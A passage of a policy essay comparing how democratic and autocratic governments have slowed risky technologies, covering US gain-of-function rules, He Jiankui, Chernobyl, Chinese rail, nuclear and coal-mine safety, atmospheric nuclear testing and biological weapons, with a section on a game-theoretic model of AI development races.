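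Covid made the subject far more political. Many Americans came to suspect that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where the United States had funded work on bat viruses. The Biden administration announced broader rules in May 2024, although *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) describes them as narrower than an earlier proposal. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the second Trump administration suspended the rules before they took effect.

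On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and some other countries. It also suspended such research elsewhere until the government had a new policy. Officials had 120 days to write one but took almost 15 months.

The suspension affected research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, as well as on exotic viruses. According to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis, the NIH had suspended more than 40 grants by July 2025, at least 22 of them for research on the disease. An NIH official had listed another 172 for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology told the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM 2025).

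The United States Government (2026) finally published its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* in July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers whose project might fall under the ban must submit a full assessment of its risks and benefits, and an independent review body must advise whether the ban applies. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country or institution of concern, but a White House group will monitor how AI is changing biology.

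The policy defines the forbidden research partly by whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which reasonable experts can interpret very differently. It calls for an end to such research "in any circumstance", but officials should weigh the possible medical benefits, according to a footnote. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that are "too permissive" or "too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy will stop useful work on common diseases if officials apply it broadly, and may change little if they apply it narrowly.

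Like the guidelines of 1976, the policy works mainly through funding. It only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar rules, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require Congress to act. In July 2025, a Senate committee voted 11 to 2 for a bill to create a permanent oversight board. The committee had approved the bill in the previous Congress too, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). Without a law, each president can rewrite the rules, as the last three have done.

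Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. In August, Cobb pointed out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that the projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended until the guidance and the review body were in place. That month the NIH also proposed to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines after nearly 50 years. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the NIH promises to extend oversight to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

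The same administration was loosening the rules on reactors and medicines, so general caution cannot explain its strictness here. Gain-of-function research has few commercial customers, and a ban mostly hurts scientists who depend on public money. Covid had also given voters a vivid reason to fear the research. Rivalry with China usually makes governments reluctant to restrain themselves, but in this case it encouraged restriction, because the laboratory that worried Americans most was in China and had been supported by their taxes.

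### He Jiankui and the law in China

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. An American magazine had exposed the project the day before. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the project because nobody knew whether the procedure was safe, and because the children could pass the changes on to their descendants.

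China's health ministry had already prohibited the gene editing of human embryos in regulations from 2003, which KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* cites. But the regulations carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* reproduces part of a commentary in which a group of Chinese bioethicists pointed out that the editing had broken administrative rules but no civil or criminal law. They thought the court had tried to fill this gap, and they praised it for doing so. In a country with stronger protections for defendants, a conviction might have been harder to get.

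China's legislature then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, as Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* explains. In 2024 the science ministry published ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research of this kind. He Jiankui left prison by April 2022 and opened a new laboratory to work on gene therapies for rare diseases. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, argues that China still has trouble enforcing its research rules because oversight is opaque and varies by region and institution.

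An autocracy therefore restrained this research about as firmly as democracies do. A 1990 German law makes it a crime to alter the genes that a child will pass on, and since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials that would create such children. The democracies wrote their bans before anyone had created such a child, while China added criminal penalties only after a scandal. China's censorship may have made such a scandal more likely, but He Jiankui kept the project secret from most of his colleagues, which a scientist could do in any country.

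### Who starts a pause, and what ends it

| Halt | Who began it | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | 7 months, longer for some work | Containment rules |
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | 7 months | Local ordinance |
| Hoechst plant, 1989 | Court | 8 months, then years of permits | National law |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Scientists | About 1 year | Government review |
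| Virus research, 2014 | White House | 3 years 2 months | Funding review |
| Virus research, 2025 | White House | At least 15 months | Partial funding ban |

Scientists began the two voluntary pauses before any government had acted. They could do this because they belonged to small communities whose members knew one another and depended on the same funders. Voters had no direct part in either pause. Public opinion did matter in Cambridge and Frankfurt, where it worked through a council or a court that could block a particular building.

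The pauses that ended did so once someone had written conditions for resuming the work, before researchers had settled how dangerous it was. Agreeing on the 1975 rules took seven months, and testing whether they were needed took another five years. Commercial value seems to have influenced how long restraint lasted more than danger did. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules within three years, when companies and foreign laboratories were eager to use the technique. The longest American funding halt affected at most 21 existing projects, all publicly funded, and no industry was waiting for their results.

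## Safety decisions in the Soviet Union and China

The claim that democracies trade speed for safety also implies that autocratic governments press ahead because nobody can stop them. China's long hesitation over GM food crops counts against this, but China lost little by doing without those crops. Reactors, trains and coal mines are a harder test, because they have killed people and mattered far more to economic plans. The Soviet Union changed its reactors after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. China slowed its fastest trains in 2011, suspended approvals of new reactors the same year, and cut deaths in its coal mines over two decades.

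### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer, so when more of the water boiled, the reaction could speed up and boil even more water.

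The shutdown system also had a flaw. Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Each RBMK rod had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, which briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in the core. Calculations made after the accident showed that with only seven, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The Chernobyl crew had raised almost all the rods during a test, and the power surged just after they started a shutdown.

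Soviet engineers had seen signs of both flaws, as IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) and the Soviet commission report reprinted in it describe.

| Year and plant | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1975, Leningrad | A fuel channel failed and radioactive material escaped | Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, and designers did not build the faster shutdown system that experts proposed |
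| 1982, Chernobyl unit 1 | Fuel failed | Very limited changes at most |
| 1983, Ignalina and Chernobyl unit 4 | Start-up tests showed that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction | The chief designer told other plants and promised changes, but made none |

The people running the reactors knew much less. Chernobyl's staff never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident. They thought the 15-rod rule kept the power evenly spread, and did not know that breaking it could make the shutdown system dangerous. An operator complained in Nuclear Engineering International that the manuals did not mention this danger. Operators have an interest in blaming the manuals, but the IAEA's experts largely agreed.

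Cost and weak oversight help explain why the flaws remained. The reactor was less stable because its designers wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry that was responsible for the reactor's design and also made the country's nuclear weapons.

Companies in democracies have ignored similar warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the incident, but these did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake in 1979. In 2008 the owner of Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but the company had not raised the plant's defences when a tsunami hit in 2011.

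### What changed after Chernobyl

Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet officials announced changes to the remaining RBMK reactors. They added at least 80 fixed absorbers to each core, redesigned the rods and switched to more enriched fuel. They also cut the time needed to lower the rods fully from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate emergency system that works in 2.5 seconds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, the new fuel made the plants more expensive to run, but the government did not plan to enclose the reactors in steel and concrete, which would have cost far more. An unelected government therefore paid for safety after a disaster, but it could have made most of these changes years earlier, since engineers had already proposed them.

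The Soviet government was slow to explain the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It made its first public announcement on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. In August a Soviet delegation told experts in Vienna that the main cause was operators breaking the rules, and Western specialists endorsed the central points of this account. In 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp. A Soviet commission concluded only in 1991, after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship, that the reactor's design had turned the operators' errors into a catastrophe. By contrast, the American commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident took seven months to publish a report that faulted the regulator, the manufacturer and the utility as well as the operators.

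The political opening also allowed the public to influence nuclear policy. Ukraine held its first competitive parliamentary election in March 1990, and that August the new parliament declared a moratorium on new reactors. It lifted the moratorium in 1993, when the country was short of energy. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

### Slower trains

In early 2011 China's fastest trains ran at 350 km/h. That February the government dismissed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, during a corruption investigation. In April, after complaints that the system was too fast and too expensive, his successor, Sheng Guangzu, announced that trains on the fastest routes would slow to 300 km/h from 1 July (AP's *China slows down showcase bullet trains*). The fatal crash near Wenzhou happened on 23 July, so it cannot have caused this first speed cut.

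Officials disagreed about the reason for slowing the trains. Sheng said lower speeds would offer "more safety" and allow a wider range of fares. The South China Morning Post's *Trains slowed 'to boost efficiency'* reports that his deputy, Hu Yadong, denied that the trains were unsafe and talked about saving energy and reducing wear. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) attributed the cut largely to fears that corruption had led to unsafe construction. As a new minister, Sheng could also slow the trains without admitting a mistake of his own, because his disgraced predecessor had set the speeds.

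At Wenzhou, one train ran into the back of another, killing 40 people and injuring nearly 200. On 10 August the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered lower speeds across the network, according to the timeline in Xin (2011), *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*. Trains would run at 200 km/h on lines built for 250, and at 160 on older lines upgraded to 200. The government also ordered safety inspections and stopped approving new rail projects. This was the first across-the-board cut in train speeds since 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains*.

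Slower trains were a poor answer to this accident, because the moving train had been doing only about 100 km/h and the main technical cause was faulty signalling. One internet user quoted in China Daily's *Decision to slow trains met with mixed response* (2011) thought the government was "barking up the wrong tree". Lower speeds do make other accidents less likely and less severe, since a train braking from 300 km/h needs about 27% less distance to stop than one braking from 350. They also add fairly little travel time. Running at top speed all the way, a train on the 1,300-kilometre Beijing–Shanghai line would take 37 minutes longer at 300 km/h than at 350.

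Public anger is the most likely reason for the August order. The government acted within three weeks of the crash, before investigators had established the cause. The investigators missed their 20 November deadline, and even state media criticised the delay (MCLC's *54 officials blamed for train crash*). Their report appeared on 28 December and blamed serious design flaws, poor management and 54 people, including Liu. The cabinet also criticised the railway ministry for releasing information too slowly, according to AFP's *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (2011). But the government also limited public pressure. The outrage online died down only after the authorities intervened to silence it, according to LaFraniere's *Design Flaws Cited in Deadly Train Crash in China* (2011).

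The Chinese government admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly and revised its plans, but it kept the high-speed programme. In *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, Yang and Cao (2012) noted that the railway ministry was also struggling with debt, so safety was not the only reason construction slowed. By the end of 2024 China had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed line.

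On 21 September 2017, seven pairs of trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *China to Raise Bullet Trains' Maximum Speed, Report Says* (2017). This gave China the world's fastest train service again (Bach, *China Just Relaunched the World's Fastest Train*, 2017). The route was popular and a source of national pride, and the lower speed limit had lasted six years, longer than either of the American halts to virus research has lasted.

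### The pause in reactor approvals

On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident began, China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. China was then building more than two dozen reactors, more than any other country, and it continued building them. Approvals resumed in October 2012, but only for sites on the coast. China's response was milder than Germany's but stricter than India's or South Korea's.

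Chinese leaders had their own reasons to slow down. In January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident, a research office of the State Council warned that provinces and companies were too enthusiastic about new nuclear plants and that rapid growth could strain quality control. The accident strengthened that argument and frightened the public. Shoppers in many cities bought up iodised salt because they believed it would protect them from radiation.

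The government has held back inland plants for much longer. Companies were already preparing sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi provinces when the pause began. An accident there could contaminate the Yangtze or its tributaries, which supply water to hundreds of millions of people. Officials in Wangjiang county, across the river from the Jiangxi site, publicly objected to the plant.

Fear of unrest has influenced other nuclear decisions. In July 2013 the southern city of Jiangmen cancelled a uranium processing plant one day after residents marched against it. Few elected governments give in that quickly. But residents who march in China risk arrest, and they cannot turn to courts or elections if officials ignore them.

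From 2022 to 2025, China's government approved ten or eleven reactors a year, all on the coast. The restriction on inland reactors has been easy to keep because companies still had coastal sites to build on.

### Fewer deaths in coal mines

By the official count, nearly 7,000 people died in Chinese coal mines in 2002 and about 230 in 2020, while output more than doubled. The death rate was very high to begin with. In 2003 it was 30 times South Africa's per tonne of coal, according to Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015).

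The Chinese government closed thousands of small mines, which had the worst safety records, and larger mines replaced many miners with machines. In 2004 it also began setting yearly limits on accidental deaths for each province, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotion. Before that, many local officials had gained more than they lost from dangerous mines, which brought in taxes and sometimes bribes. Beijing had to deal with the anger after each disaster, so it had good reason to make local officials face consequences too.

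How well this control worked depended on who ran a company. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared publicly traded industrial firms in China, not only mines. It counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. From 2008 to 2013, connected firms had 8.4 workplace deaths a year per 100,000 employees, and other firms had 2.4 (NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*).

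Even after allowing for differences in how dangerous the firms' work was, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate two to three times as high at connected firms. The pattern also held when they compared the same firm over time. In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer major safety violations at connected firms, which suggests that these firms could skip precautions. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to win promotion. Central pressure therefore seems to have saved lives, but connected firms could partly escape it.

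Safety also seems to have given way when energy was scarce. In late 2021 the government responded to power shortages by ordering mines to produce more coal. The official death count rose from 178 in 2021 to 245 in 2022, though it was still far below the 2002 level.

### Disasters, dirty air and carbon dioxide

Judging whether autocracies protect people less well on average requires comparing many countries rather than looking at individual decisions. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) covers 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Leaders who need millions of votes have more reason to pay for flood defences than leaders who need only the support of a few generals.

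*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), which reviews the later research, also finds that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability. Its own analysis finds that countries with larger public sectors are better at preventing harm from extreme events. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a capable state, which some autocracies also have.

Results on air pollution are similar. Bernauer and Koubi (2009), in *Effects of political institutions on air quality*, compared levels of sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, in 107 cities in 42 countries between 1971 and 1996. More democratic countries had cleaner air, and among democracies, presidential systems had cleaner air than parliamentary ones. Bernauer et al. (2025), in *Can democracy protect lower income countries from becoming pollution havens*, caution that most such findings come from richer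 countries.

Carbon dioxide emissions do not follow the same pattern. In *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions*, Escher and Walter-Rogg (2023) examined whether particular institutions, such as contested elections or active citizens' groups, were associated with falling emissions per person in 66 democracies and 69 autocracies from 1990 to 2020. They analysed the two groups separately, so they did not test whether democracies emit less.

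They found that democracies where citizens' groups took more part in politics had a better trend over the three decades, but increases in participation went with higher emissions from one year to the next. Autocracies with more local and regional democracy also had a better long-term trend, except where the army had a strong hold over the leader. Stronger electoral accountability made no clear difference in democracies. The models of yearly changes explained only about 5% of the variation in democracies and 2% in autocracies, so other causes mattered far more.

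The difference between the two gases makes sense if elected governments mainly protect their own voters from harm they can notice. People breathe sulphur dioxide in the city where a factory or power station emits it. Carbon dioxide does most of its damage in other countries or to people who cannot vote yet, while today's voters pay to cut it.

### Why official accident figures may be too low

All these comparisons depend on governments counting honestly. An official whose career depends on a low death toll can either prevent accidents or hide them, and hiding them is often easier. Reporters, opposition politicians and victims' lawyers can expose a false count in a democracy. The central government of an autocracy may have no independent source to check the count against, and it may not want the true figure published. For example, after anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk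 in 1979, the Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

China's death ceilings created this temptation. In a 2017 study of the ceilings, the two economists who had examined political connections found that many provinces reported totals just below their limit and very few just above it. Careful officials might prevent a few more accidents near the limit, but such a sharp drop suggests that some officials changed the numbers.

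The fall in coal deaths is too large for false reporting to explain. Even if mines reported every death in 2002 but hid three out of four in 2020, the true toll would still have fallen from 7,000 to about 920, a drop of 87%.

Air pollution figures allow a more direct check. In the 2010s China switched from monitoring stations that local officials could interfere with to automatic ones that sent readings straight to Beijing. Greenstone, He and colleagues found in 2022 that reported levels of coarse particles rose 35% immediately after the change. The earlier figures must have been too low, because the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The central government made the switch itself because it wanted reliable figures for its campaign against pollution.

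If autocracies understate their deaths and pollution more than democracies do, the studies of disasters and air quality probably underestimate democracy's advantage. Missing data can have a similar effect, because cities in less democratic countries are less likely to monitor their air, and the unmonitored cities may well be among the dirtiest.

Democracies differ from the Soviet and Chinese governments less in their willingness to slow down than in how much they disclose. Soviet and Chinese leaders accepted higher costs, slower trains and fewer new reactors when they feared another disaster or public anger, much as elected leaders have. But their citizens had no way to discover a danger that officials were hiding. Chernobyl's operators, for example, could not have learned about the tests at Ignalina from a Soviet newspaper. Citizens also had no way to force a change that their leaders did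 not want.

Democracies do not always disclose accidents either, especially when weapons are involved. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared that publishing it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the government did not release it until 1988.

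## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: safety under military rivalry

Britain built the Windscale reactors in a hurry because it wanted a nuclear bomb. Governments have more reason to take such risks, and to hide them, with weapons than with civil technologies. A country that is slow to approve GM maize can buy the grain abroad, but one that falls behind in weapons may fear for its survival. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect a democracy to slow down if it leads its rival. The United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons in the early 1950s, so its decisions about testing them show what one democracy did with a lead.

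### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first powerful AI. The model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own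 choice.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Team A has 0.8 and team B has 0.5, a gap of 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by choosing just under 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so B will race. In general, B can win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is A's safety and Δ is the gap. This is not worth doing if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

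s ≤ Δ / e

A can therefore set its safety level as high as 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and still win the race, with a 40% chance of disaster. If the gap were only 0.1, the chance would be 80%, and with a gap of 0.5 or more, A could be completely safe. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but enmity rose to 1, the chance would be 70%.

The model supports the idea that a lead allows a country to take more care over safety. But it does not include regime type, so in the model a dictatorship would take as much care as a democracy with the same lead and enmity.

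The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It gives the average chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

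These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on such a scale. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race with many rounds, in which only the teams that skip precautions run the risk. Neither assumption fits bomb tests well, since most of the harm fell on people who lived downwind and had no say in the race.

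Other critics question the trade between safety and speed. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant argued that developers may need some safety for their AI to work at all, and another suggested adding a government regulator to the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a drawback of racing that the model leaves out. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it.

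Later models differ on whether great danger stops a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), found that a high risk rules out racing. They also found that rivals are less able to hold back when capabilities are hidden, while Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities makes a race safer. These two results may differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and make no agreements, so they never need to check on each other.

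Experimental evidence supports part of the theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on their opponent's last move.

### Fallout over Utah

The United States conducted about 235 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1962, mostly in Nevada and the Pacific (Simmons and Spencer 1979). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the tests and was also responsible for protecting the public from them. The Soviet nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before 1984.

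On 19 May 1953 the AEC exploded a bomb called Harry in Nevada, about twice as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The wind shifted, and the radioactive cloud passed over St. George, a town of 4,500 people in Utah. *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016) describes how the AEC's monitor there, Frank Butrico, measured dangerous levels at about nine in the morning. He showered and changed his clothes on advice from the test site, but did not pass the advice on, which he later regretted. The AEC recommended that residents stay indoors for three hours, but only after the fallout had peaked. It instructed Butrico to tell people that radioactivity was slightly above normal and not harmful.

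Three days later, AEC commissioner Eugene Zuckert told a meeting that the tests had caused "a serious psychological problem" and that one more incident could end testing in the United States. Officials therefore knew that voters might stop the tests, and they responded with a film assuring people that fallout was nothing to worry about.

Almost 4,400 sheep died in the area that spring and summer. One of the veterinarians who investigated wrote that radiation was "at least a contributing factor", but the AEC concluded in its formal report in January 1954 that radiation had nothing to do with the deaths. A family of ranchers sued but lost in 1956 after government witnesses blamed malnutrition and the weather. Scott Matheson, later Utah's governor, recalled that people doubted this explanation but "were used to accepting whatever the government said".

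Some of the official reassurance was true on average. *Dangers from Tests*, a newspaper report from April 1955, quotes AEC chairman Lewis Strauss as saying that fallout from Nevada had "barely added" to natural radiation. The extra dose was small for most Americans, but it was higher in places like St. George. In 1957 the AEC's own medical advisers called the harm "well within tolerable limits" but still recommended keeping tests to a minimum, according to *Atom Tests "Should Be Kept To Minimum"*. Many small doses can add up to many illnesses. A 1997 assessment by the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). Congress had ordered the study in a law signed in January 1983.

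At House subcommittee hearings on the tests in 1979, Harold Knapp, a former AEC scientist, testified that fallout was the main cause of the sheep deaths (Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*). The subcommittee's 1980 report concluded that the government had known of the danger and "failed to provide adequate protection". In 1984 a federal judge held the government liable for ten cases of cancer, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from most lawsuits over policy choices. Congress apologised in October 1990 and offered $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. It raised the sum to $100,000 in 2025.

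### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons, when planners had expected 6. The test made nearby islanders seriously ill, and American forces evacuated 236 of them, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The people of Rongelap, 110 miles away, waited two days for evacuation. The Marshallese lived under American administration but could not vote in American elections. Their representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. The US government called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" but carried on with the remaining tests in the series.

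The US government had planned to keep the explosion secret. The plan failed when 23 Japanese fishermen returned to port on 14 March. Fallout had also landed on them, although their boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. According to the National Security Archive, that area was meant to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. American specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained. One of the fishermen died that September. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million, while Marshallese victims of the fallout received nothing until the mid-1960s. The United States needed Japan as an ally, and the islanders had much less power to embarrass Washington.

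After India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against one on 30 April 1954. They thought the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking a moratorium. The lead was therefore a reason to keep testing, the opposite of what Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the Joint Chiefs did not think testing might destroy their own country. But it shows that a government can choose to protect a lead rather than use it to slow down for safety.

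### The campaign and the treaty

American voters had some chance to choose in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. He lost heavily, though mostly for other reasons. Opposition to the tests then grew. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. That December, doctors and scientists in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into milk and then into bones. Their results, published from 1961, showed the levels rising. The survey mattered because it helped parents picture an invisible, worldwide hazard in their own children. In November 1961 about 50,000 women marched against nuclear weapons in 60 American cities.

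Soviet critics had fewer ways to object. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume testing, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials. Sakharov could not organise a march or publish his objections in a newspaper.

By then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing without a treaty, for almost three years from November 1958. The Soviet Union broke this informal moratorium on 1 September 1961 and in October exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The Joint Chiefs had been right that the Soviet Union might abandon a halt when it suited its leaders. The United States responded by resuming underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April.

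The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union keener on an agreement. They tried to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect violations from a distance, so neither had to trust the other or admit inspectors. The treaty also put little constraint on the military. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous underground testing programme, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

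Testing continued underground. The United States conducted 828 underground tests in Nevada, most of them after the treaty, and some leaked radioactive material into the air (The Ogden Valley News, 1999). The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the harm voters had complained about, but it did not slow the arms race much. Congress did not impose a moratorium on all American nuclear tests until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

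France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, refused to sign. President Charles de Gaulle saw the treaty as a way for the leading powers to keep their advantage. France tested in the atmosphere over French Polynesia from 1966 to 1974, even after the International Court of Justice asked it in 1973 to stop while the court considered complaints from Australia and New Zealand. It did not pass a compensation law until 2010. China, an autocracy, also stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Two democracies and an autocracy signed, and the democracy and autocracy that refused had both started later. A country's position in the race therefore explains the split better than its regime type does. This pattern also fits the experiment in which people who were behind took more risks.

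### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it. A summary that National Security Council staff prepared that October explains why this was easy. Biological weapons were hard to control, unpredictable in their effects, and would add little in a nuclear war. Lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility", and keeping a full capability would have "unacceptable" political consequences. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured limiting the work to defensive research. The staff also believed that no country considered such weapons important to its security, so they saw little risk of falling behind a rival.

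The public had become more hostile to these weapons too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah near an army nerve gas testing ground. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and chemical defoliants in Vietnam. According to the National Security Archive, the biologist Matthew Meselson also gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use.

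The decision on chemical weapons suggests that military value mattered more than public anger. The same review covered chemical and biological weapons, and most of the anger was about chemical weapons. But the military saw a use for nerve gas on a European battlefield, where American officials thought the Soviet Union had stronger chemical forces. Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept a stockpile for retaliation. The United States did not finish destroying its chemical weapons until 2023.

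### The Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspections. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

In congressional testimony titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) said that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, just before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. A small group of scientists, generals and arms industry officials kept the programme going. In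 Wilson's terms, its benefits were concentrated on a few insiders, while the people at risk did not know it existed and could not organise against it.

American deception may have encouraged the Soviet biological weapons program. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent claimed that the United States was secretly continuing. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought this might have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he had seen never mention it, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence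 about a decision made in 1971.

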